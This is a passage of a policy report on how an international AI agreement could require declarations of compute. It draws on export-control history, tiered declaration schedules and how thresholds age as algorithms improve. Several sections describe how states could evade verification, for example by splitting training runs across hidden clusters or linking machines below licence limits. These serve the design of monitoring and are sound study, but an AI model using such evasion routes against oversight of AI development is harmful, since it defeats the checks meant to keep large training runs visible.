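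Take a small server with two ordinary processors. Each has 16 cores that run at 3 billion cycles per second and perform 16 operations per cycle:

- Speed of one processor: 16 × 16 × 3 × 10⁹ = 7.68 × 10¹¹, or 0.768 trillion operations per second
- APP of the server: 0.3 × 0.768 + 0.3 × 0.768 ≈ 0.46 WT

The first limit was 0.75 WT, so this server would not have needed a licence. Two vector processors of the same speed would have scored 1.38 WT and needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the 0.3 weight roughly approximates how the two kinds of machine compared on a range of scientific programs.

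APP suits the simulation of weapons and aircraft, which needs high-precision arithmetic, but it measures AI hardware badly. By Nvidia's published figures, a server with eight H100s scores about 161 WT if the chips count as non-vector processors. A server with eight of the newer B300s scores only about 3 WT, although each B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. The score fell because Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit hardware, which AI developers rarely use.

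### The thresholds since 1996

The table shows the main changes but omits some intermediate ones. The American thresholds are those for sales to countries such as China and Russia. Figures up to 2002 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), GAO's 2002 report and the Bureau of Export Administration. Later figures come from the notices that put Wassenaar decisions into American law, including the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), Federal Register (2016), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018).

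| Decision | Who decided | Licence needed above | In force in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | United States | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | 1996 |
| August 2000 | United States | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | 2000 |
| December 2000 | Wassenaar | 28,000 MTOPS (previously 6,500) | March 2002 |
| January 2001 | United States | 85,000 MTOPS | 2001 |
| January 2002 | United States | 190,000 MTOPS | 2002 |
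| December 2005 | Wassenaar | 0.75 WT | April 2006 |
| December 2011 | Wassenaar | 3 WT | 2012 |
| December 2015 | Wassenaar | 12.5 WT | 2016 |
| December 2016 | Wassenaar | 16 WT | September 2017 |
| December 2017 | Wassenaar | 29 WT | 2018 |
| December 2021 | Wassenaar | 70 WT | March 2023 |

No fixed rate converts MTOPS into WT, because the formulas count different operations. The average annual increase therefore needs a separate calculation for each:

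- United States, January 1996 to January 2002: 190,000 ÷ 2,000 = 95, and 95^(1/6) ≈ 2.14, or about 114 percent a year. Starting from the civilian level of 7,000, it was about 73 percent.
- Wassenaar, December 2005 to December 2021: 70 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 93, and 93^(1/16) ≈ 1.33, or about 33 percent a year.

The change of formula also made a large relaxation of the controls harder to see. Between 2002 and 2006, the United States licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them would have needed no licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

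### Ordinary machines kept crossing the line

The US government raised the limits to keep pace with commercial computers. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and a 6,100 MTOPS chip was due that autumn. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. The government set the new limit just above that, at 28,000 MTOPS.

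A 1997 US law requires the president, before raising the limit, to tell Congress whether other countries sell comparable computers, what military uses the newly decontrolled computers could have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found that the presidents' reports fell short. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications, but a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. In February 2000, GAO had also complained that officials justified an earlier increase by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term.

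The forecast could be wrong. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, requested the threshold increase that took effect in 2002. The government's report to Congress named ten companies that would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, at close to 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted the companies in May 2002, only Unisys was making one. Defense officials told GAO that the limit had been determined by the market and by what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

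The Defense Department later replied that it could not assess every military use because there were too many and computers changed too fast. That is a fair complaint about the law, but it means nobody had worked out how much computing power was dangerous before deciding how much could be exported.

The most recent rise had a similar cause. By 2021, commercial servers with 32 processor sockets were close to the 29 WT limit, and their makers expected servers with the next generation of chips to exceed it. Banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted these machines for large databases. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), members chose 70 WT to leave room for a few years of growth. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, since the new limit only kept pace with the technology.

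American companies waited about 15 months for that change, partly because the government had to report to Congress 60 days before it took effect. The threshold increase agreed in December 2000 also took about 15 months to enter the American list.

### Linking machines to get around the limit

An exporter needed a licence for one fast computer but not for a shipment of slower ones. GAO reported in December 2000 that people had linked readily available machines into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new American limit. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a country the limit covered. GAO called the controls ineffective because they applied to each machine separately. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had already warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

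Officials disagreed about how good these clusters were. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters could not match purpose-built machines, but the State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible. In 2002 GAO objected that a higher limit would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build. GAO's objection suggests that the control still caused delay and extra work, although it could not keep a determined buyer below the stated speed.

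The lists deal with part of the problem. The 2006 rule required a licence to export circuit boards and similar assemblies specially designed to combine processors into a computer above the limit, even if each assembly was below it. It also covered equipment specially designed to link computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second. It exempted assemblies for products whose largest version stayed below the limit.

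But under the notes to the APP formula, exporters do not add up processors that communicate over a local network. If a buyer connected 100 of the small servers in the earlier example this way, their combined rating would be 46 WT, about 61 times the 2006 limit. For licensing, they would still count as 100 separate computers of 0.46 WT each. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this gap. It noted that Chinese clusters of ordinary machines were already among the world's 500 fastest computers, and it aimed the new formula at specialised systems that governments could still control.

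### What consensus has done to the lists since 2022

Any member can veto a change to the lists. Russia has vetoed updates since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the group has no procedure for expelling a member and that any attempt to expel Russia would need Russia's own vote. Adding a new technology to the lists can take up to three years.

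Members still change some entries on the lists. At their December 2025 meeting, they updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes and removed some temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), which does not mention computers. The list that the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department applies still had the 70 WT limit in September 2025. If the limit had kept rising at 33 percent a year after December 2021, it would have reached about 220 WT by December 2025. It is unclear whether anybody has proposed raising it again.

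Members have controlled newer technologies through national rules, including the American thresholds for AI chips. In 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and others added their own controls on items such as quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. That September, the United States created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls. The exception initially covered 24 technologies and eleven partner countries, though not every partner qualified for every technology. The EU's November 2025 update was its first to include items that the international groups had not agreed on.

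This lets willing governments move faster, but their lists can differ. A company may need a licence for a product that a competitor in another country can export without one.

### What a compute declaration could copy

A published formula would also work well in an AI compute agreement. An exporter and a licensing officer can both calculate APP from a manufacturer's data sheet and get the same answer. A formula for AI chips would have to count operations on low-precision numbers, as TPP does. Before changing the formula, the parties should rate existing machines under both versions, so that a change of unit does not remove hardware from control unnoticed, as one did in 2006.

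Regular technical review would also be useful. Wassenaar's experts revise the lists every year, so correcting a number does not require a new treaty. The limits should all be in one place. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that officials had repeatedly raised the main limit but overlooked a related limit of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in its rules.

The reason for raising export-control thresholds would not apply to a compute agreement. Governments use export controls to deny buyers something they cannot easily get elsewhere, so they gain little by restricting a computer that is widely sold. A declaration is meant to show how much computing a state has, and a chip remains just as useful for training after it becomes common. If the parties raised MIRI's limit of 16 H100s as fast as Wassenaar raised its own from 2005 to 2021, the limit would reach about 1,500 H100s after 16 years.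 An undeclared cluster of that size could perform the banned 10²⁴ operations in about eight days, while 16 H100s would take about two years.

Governments that rely on export licensing also lose track of hardware after the sale. American officials were supposed to check how Chinese buyers used certain computers, but China's government controlled the schedule, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding. A compute agreement would need to count installed machines, including those a state had built for itself, and give inspectors a right of access that did not depend on the host's schedule.

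A compute agreement also could not let each state set its own threshold for declaring hardware. In January 2002 the United States raised its export control threshold to 190,000 MTOPS while the other Wassenaar members stayed at 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage. A state that raised its own threshold under a compute agreement would stop reporting some of its hardware.

The parties would also need a way to change the limit when one of them objects. Otherwise, the old limit would stay in force and cover more machines each year as computers get faster. At first this would mainly create paperwork, but an objection could also block a lower limit if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous.

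## Turning the treaty models into a tiered declaration for compute

A compute agreement could borrow its structure from the chemical and nuclear regimes. Larger clusters and training runs would need fuller declarations, as more dangerous chemicals do. Ordinary data centres that could hold AI chips would have their own category, as versatile chemical plants do. Exporters would report sales of chip-making machines and large shipments of chips, much as nuclear suppliers control the items on a trigger list.

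### Where the borrowed parts fit badly

The chemical schedules rank different substances, whereas compute tiers would rank different amounts of the same thing. Sarin is in Schedule 1 because of what it is. A rack of H100s in a banned project is identical to one in a translation service, so compute tiers have to be based on size. But size is weak evidence of purpose. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no peaceful uses, while AI companies also use their largest clusters to serve ordinary customers. A treaty could not limit the top compute tier to a tiny national total, as the chemical treaty does for Schedule 1, without closing lawful businesses.

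The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans weapons by purpose, regardless of which chemicals its schedules list. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues would instead presume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, but a developer that miscounted its operations would face the same presumption as one that set out to deceive.

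The owner of a general-purpose data centre could convert it to train large AI models, much as the owner of a pesticide factory could convert it to make chemical weapons. The data centre already has power, cooling and trained staff. But a chemical plant may already contain all the equipment needed to make a poison, whereas a data centre without AI chips cannot train a large model until thousands of them are delivered. A verifier would therefore learn more from delivery records than from visiting the data centre. A visit is also less informative than at a chemical plant, where a sample can contain traces of a nerve agent, because a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing.

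Scher and colleagues would shrink this category by asking states to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers. They concede that mixed sites are common and that separating the hardware might be more trouble than monitoring everything together.

Trigger lists suit the chip industry because few companies supply it. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would start where the processors and high-bandwidth memory are made and continue until the finished chips are installed. Sales of AI chips between member states would normally be approved. Selling chip-making machines would require the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China. The stricter rule makes sense because a machine can keep producing undeclared chips.

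The "especially designed or prepared" standard from nuclear agreements doesn't work for chipmaking machines, because a machine that prints AI chips can also print phone processors. A treaty would have to describe these machines by technical specification, as the nuclear dual-use list does.

### What each tier could contain

At the lowest tier, a state could report only the national total for each type of chip in its small clusters, much as the IAEA's Additional Protocol treats small uranium stocks. Its government would keep a record of the clusters' addresses but would not have to declare them.

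At the next tier, the state would name each site and its owner, and list the types and numbers of chips. MIRI's register also includes how the chips are connected, which helps show whether two sites could share a training run. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

Neither MIRI's register nor the revoked American order covered a site's electrical capacity, but it would be a useful addition because verifiers could check it against the declared compute without counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of capacity for its computers and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, a site that declared 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 8.4 megawatts. If it declared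 100 megawatts, it might have older chips, ordinary servers or room to grow, and the verifier could ask about the excess capacity.

At the highest tier, the state would declare individual training runs. A short form could give the developer, the site, the estimated FLOP, the start date and any earlier model the run builds on. MIRI's draft would require much more, including all the training code and data.

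*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why sites are easier to declare than runs. In its scheme, organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A full declaration of use contains the model's weights (its trained parameters), its data and its training code. A competitor that obtained the weights and algorithms would have the developer's most valuable property, while a list of data centres would be much less directly useful to it.

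### An illustrative schedule

The table is this report's own illustration for an agreement that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. No government or research group has proposed the table's scheme as a whole.

| Category | Threshold | What the state declares | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small clusters | Above 16 and up to 1,000 H100-equivalents | National total for each chip type | No |
| Medium sites | Above 1,000 and up to 10,000 | Location, owner, main users, chip types and numbers, power capacity | No |
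| Large sites | Above 10,000 | The same, plus serial numbers and networking | Yes |
| General-purpose data centres | Above 10 megawatts, with at most 1,000 H100-equivalents | Location, operator, power capacity, number of AI chips | Random sample |
| Training runs, short form | Above 10²² FLOP | Developer, site, estimated FLOP, start date, earlier models used | No |
| Training runs, full form | Above 5 × 10²³ FLOP | The same, plus supervised access to code and data | Yes, before the run starts |
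| Chip transfers | Above 16 H100-equivalents to one buyer within three months | Sender, receiver, chip types, serial numbers | Spot checks |
| Chip-making equipment | Every listed machine | Seller, buyer, place of installation | Yes, at the factory |

The limit of 16 comes from MIRI's draft, which would require an address for every cluster above that size. Reporting only totals is less intrusive but leaves a serious gap, because a cluster of 900 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 13 days, at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, while appearing only as part of a national figure. Governments would therefore need to keep a record of the addresses and give them to the verifier if it had grounds to ask.

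Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence above about 1,000 H100s. The inspection threshold of 10,000 is roughly the smallest size that outsiders can expect to find, and it keeps the ten-to-one ratio that the Chemical Weapons Convention uses for Schedule 2. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They add that a practical threshold might be far higher, perhaps in the hundreds of thousands of chips.

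The line for general-purpose data centres follows from a proposal by Scher and Thiergart to exclude sites that cannot support a large training run. A short declaration would let a site's owner show that the site should be exempt from closer monitoring.

The short form for training runs starts at 10²² FLOP, the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft, but does not require inspectors to approve each run.

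For transfers, MIRI's draft requires notice of every planned movement of AI chips. A minimum of 16 H100-equivalents would exempt most small buyers, and adding up three months of shipments, as the IAEA does for nuclear exports, would stop a seller from splitting a large order to stay below it. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because hidden sites may be hard to detect and new methods may let many small sites work together. This is a good reason to include transfers in the declaration.

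Equipment has no minimum quantity because a single undeclared production line could undermine every other entry in the schedule.

### Declaring at half the limit

The threshold for the full form is half the level at which training becomes illegal. Baker and colleagues suggest such a buffer because a state could split a violation between a declared cluster and a hidden one. If the state performed 6 × 10²³ unreported operations on each, a verifier that needs at least 10²⁴ operations in one place to detect them would find nothing, although the total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ exceeds that level.

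If the verifier can instead detect anything above 5 × 10²³ in each place, the most a state can hide is:

**5 × 10²³ + 5 × 10²³ = 10²⁴ FLOP**

More hiding places require a larger buffer. Baker and colleagues note that a hidden cluster could be inside a known data centre or in a separate building. Halving the second allowance again gives each of these two places 2.5 × 10²³, and the three allowances still add up to 10²⁴. The method works only if the verifier adds up all the unreported computing within each place, since a state could otherwise split the work into smaller pieces.

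The buffer also allows for honest errors. If a developer estimates that a run will take just under 5 × 10²³ FLOP and the estimate is 30 percent too low, the run actually takes about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still legal.

A declaration triggered at half the limit gives little warning on a large cluster. A developer would need about a year to get from half the limit to the limit with 16 H100s, but about 14 hours with 10,000. The declaration therefore has to come before the run starts, based on the planned total.

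### How many sites would be in scope

Nobody has published a complete count of AI data centres by size. The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI's search for large sites. Its June 2026 data lists 25 operating sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 14 with between 10,000 and 100,000. The 25 largest held about 89 percent of the computing power in the list.

These are minimum figures. By late November the database had grown to 99 sites, some of them probably still under construction. In early December Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

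The maximum number of sites at each threshold is easier to calculate. The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. Dividing that total by each threshold gives the number of sites if every chip were in a site of exactly that size.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Known operating sites, June 2026 | Maximum possible, March 2026 |
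|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 | 202 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 2,020 |
| 1,000 | No reliable count | 20,200 |
| 16 | No data | About 1.26 million |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a separate database of more than 500 clusters, which is the closest available to a count for the 1,000 threshold. The database includes planned systems and older, smaller ones. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* explains that the minimum size for systems after 2024 is 1,000 H100-equivalents, so the database provides almost no information about the clusters between 16 and 1,000 that MIRI's draft would add.

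The true number at the 16-chip threshold is certainly far below the maximum, because most chips are in large sites. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. If these companies kept that share and had no small sites, everyone else's chips could form at most about 366,000 clusters of 16. Updating each entry every 90 days, as MIRI's draft requires, would produce up to about 1.5 million reports a year.

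A threshold of 10,000 would probably bring in a few hundred sites. That looks manageable compared with the more than 700 nuclear facilities that Scher and colleagues count under IAEA monitoring, or the 5,502 industrial sites declared to the OPCW. With a threshold of 1,000, the number of sites could plausibly reach the OPCW's scale. With a threshold of 16, nobody can yet say how large an inspectorate the treaty would need.

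### Commercial and military secrecy

Companies would object that rivals could learn their expansion plans from a list of sites, but much of this information is already public for the largest sites. Epoch AI's database lists the location, power and construction progress of major American data centres. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. A declaration would reveal more about smaller sites, and about details such as chip types and customers.

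Training runs need stronger protection. MIRI's draft would let the treaty's staff see code and data only under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices. Baker and colleagues prefer technical protection, such as Confidential Computing. This feature of some chips lets several parties submit encrypted information to a program they have all examined. The chip runs only that program and releases only the result, such as whether a model passed a test.

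The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break current versions. They also suggest small computing clusters, secured by both sides, that would take in large amounts of secret information and release only a short answer. Until engineers have built and tested such systems, a state that submits a full declaration of use is trusting inspectors with its companies' most valuable secrets.

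Military clusters are harder to accommodate because their existence may be as secret as their contents. The argument that facility lists give competitors little help is therefore weaker for armed forces than for companies. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may still have to cover it. They propose special-purpose monitoring devices in data centres, and a data centre checked by both sides where tests could run without exposing the contents. They think a few years of serious effort could make this workable.

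They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, so a first agreement should leave out chips installed in them. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce the need for inspectors to enter military bases. A treaty could instead accept only totals for military clusters, as the IAEA does for submarine fuel, but a state could then move a forbidden run to an exempt site.

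### Declarations as target lists

An adversary could use a register of data centres to plan an attack. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1991 START I treaty included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams. Baker and colleagues add that states could rely on deterrence and physical protection of the sites.

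The precedent is reassuring for the United States and China, but less reassuring for a country with one large data centre and no means of retaliation. START I involved only a few governments, while a global register could have many more readers. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips in a few declared places are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement, so a government that joined would be deliberately accepting some of this vulnerability.

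A treaty could restrict exact coordinates to the verifier and give other members only regional totals. Scher and Thiergart describe a technical alternative that could reveal a chip's general area, but not its address, by measuring how quickly it responds to servers in known locations. Each chip would have to protect a secret key, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

### Universities and small companies

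How much of the burden falls on researchers depends on the threshold. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025) lists a cluster of 752 H100s at Linköping University in Sweden and one of 2,800 at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. A threshold of 1,000 would cover KAUST's cluster but not Linköping's. Even a threshold of 10,000 would cover two public research machines in Europe. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 23,536 GH200s, chips comparable to the H100, in Germany's JUPITER and 10,752 in Switzerland's Alps. All four clusters would fall far below a threshold of 100,000.

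Baker and colleagues favour a high threshold partly because checking small clusters would mean intruding on less powerful systems and perhaps on consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues defend their much lower limit by pointing to the price of 16 H100s. That answers the concern about hobbyists, but many university departments and start-ups can afford half a million dollars of equipment. Scher and colleagues do not think moving chips to a larger data centre would be too onerous for these owners, but a laboratory that bought 20 H100s with a research grant would still have to pay for removal and hosting.

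Under the illustrative schedule, such a laboratory would report its chips to its own government, which would add them to the national total. The laboratory could keep the chips where they are, and the international body would contact it only if it planned a training run above 10²² FLOP or the verifier had grounds to ask for its address.

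## How thresholds age and how they can be revised

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents affects few laboratories today because that much hardware costs about half a million dollars. As chips get cheaper, more laboratories, companies and eventually hobbyists will exceed it, although a cluster at the limit will be no faster than it is today. If the limit stays fixed, it will therefore cover too many clusters. A fixed limit on training runs will instead miss more and more capable models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a run just below 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

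Export-control officials dealt with the first problem by repeatedly raising their limits. In an AI agreement, that remedy would make the second problem worse.

### How fast chips get cheaper

Epoch AI estimates hardware progress by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 49 percent more performance each year after inflation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI measures performance in TPP, the unit MIRI's draft treaty uses to define an H100-equivalent, so the rate applies directly to the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

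Five years after 2025, hardware at that limit would cost:

- At 49 percent a year: $500,000 ÷ 1.49⁵ ≈ $68,000
- At 36 percent a year: $500,000 ÷ 1.36⁵ ≈ $107,000
- At 66 percent a year: $500,000 ÷ 1.66⁵ ≈ $40,000

An older estimate of about 30 percent a year, which Scher and Thiergart used, would give $135,000.

Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Buyers of the newest chips can do better than the average. In late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 gave about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, so these buyers could already reach the limit for less than $250,000.

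### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). People usually round this to a threefold reduction a year. The 2026 paper also cites a similar rate for image recognition, where the compute needed halved every nine months, and a study of what companies charge to run models. In that study, the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.22-fold a year, even after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

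Ho has since become less confident in the threefold figure. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This is Ho's personal view, not an official Epoch AI estimate. Newer data have also widened the 2024 study's confidence interval, from roughly 1.8–6.3 times a year to 1.5–64.

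Other estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6 times a year if the training data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each capability score, and finds a weighted average of about 60 times a year.

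The table shows how much these differences matter for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Today's run that 10²⁴ FLOP would match in two years | Time until 10²⁴ matches today's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | 10× | 10²⁶ | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 years |

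The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, and because benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. Small samples can also give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, algorithms would become 5¹², or about 244 million, times more efficient.

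The researchers are also measuring different things. Some of the gain in small models comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger "teacher". Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Distillation does little to push models beyond the best existing one. If a treaty stopped larger runs, the highest rates would therefore probably apply only while small models were catching up with today's best ones. That would still be a large change for a treaty whose ban starts well below the size of today's largest runs.

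Better algorithms also shrink the clusters that a verifier needs to find. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later, too few for outsiders to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden clusters would be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall. They expect monitoring at declared sites to hold up better, because inspectors can check each chip. If thresholds fell far enough, even the controls on chip factories would weaken, since a state could break the agreement with simpler chips from a small secret plant.

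### Larger runs and frontier models below the threshold

Developers are also using more compute to train models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. That listing may be out of date, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

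More and more training runs exceed any fixed FLOP threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that about 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranged from 61 in its cautious scenario to 528 in its aggressive one. These counts leave out unpublished models and later versions built from the same initial run, so the number of declarations under a treaty could be higher.

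An agency that receives too many declarations will want to raise its threshold, but that could exempt some of the most capable models available. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even so, California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would leave out some models that Anthropic says advanced the frontier.

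The poster called this bad news for agreements that rely on compute. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days, at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation. Its owner would also need Anthropic's methods and data to train a comparable model, but the compute would no longer require a site so large that outsiders would almost certainly notice it.

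### Would an agreement slow algorithmic progress?

All these rates come from a period when companies were free to do research and build larger models. MIRI's draft would restrict both. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors could interview these researchers, and governments could protect whistleblowers.

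There is some evidence that a limit on training compute would slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that researchers have mistaken the effects of larger training runs for steady invention. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Ho's essay, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Developers would then have gained efficiency every year just by training larger transformers, and a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop further gains of this kind.

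The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since models improved last year without much growth in training compute. Data improvements would be harder to stop with a treaty. MIRI's draft covers data curation and generation, but people can prepare better training examples without a large cluster.

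The drafters also cannot rely on compute limits to stop secret research. A run below 10²² FLOP needs no report, and the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used no more than a ten-thousandth of that. Secret researchers would still struggle to tell which of their discoveries mattered, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

Progress could also speed up. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems may take over algorithm research relatively early, because it consists mostly of standard research and engineering. As one sign of AI assistance in software work, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding work on about 8 percent of working days, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. A treaty that allowed people to keep using such systems would have to prevent those systems from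 helping with banned research.

I think a well-enforced research ban would probably slow algorithmic progress to below threefold a year, but nobody has measured the effect, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work. Progress also sometimes comes in jumps, so a low average rate would be only limited reassurance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty therefore needs a way to change its thresholds quickly, even if they rarely need changing.

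### Changing one threshold affects the others

If the parties lowered the threshold for MIRI's training ban to 10²³ FLOP without changing the cluster limit, 16 undeclared H100s would reach the threshold in 73 days instead of two years. To make it take two years again, the parties would have to lower the cluster limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents, which five RTX 4090 gaming cards would exceed.

Scher and colleagues recognise that thresholds cannot keep falling. If progress is threefold a year, a limit that started at 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 8 after about eight months and to 1 after two and a half years. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research.

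### Ways to revise a threshold

The simplest method is to write a fixed number into the agreement and renegotiate it when it stops working. Every party knows its obligations, and nobody can change them without its consent. But any party that prefers the old number can keep it by stalling. As algorithms improve, a state with good researchers and few chips gains most from delay, because it can build more capable models without exceeding the limit. As chips get cheaper, delay mainly hurts governments with many small owners to register, but it could also help a state hide a cluster, because inspectors would have more paperwork.

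Automatic indexing avoids new negotiations. The agreement could divide its FLOP threshold by an assumed rate of progress each year:

**threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ (annual rate)ᵗ**

If the threshold is divided by three each year, 10²⁴ would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. If algorithms actually improved tenfold a year, the threshold would need to be 10²², so the indexed number would be 11 times too high. If they improved only 1.6-fold a year, it would be about 3.5 times too low and would ban runs that posed no new danger. The error also compounds each year. But indexing shifts the usual advantage of delay to states that want stricter limits, because the threshold falls unless somebody acts.

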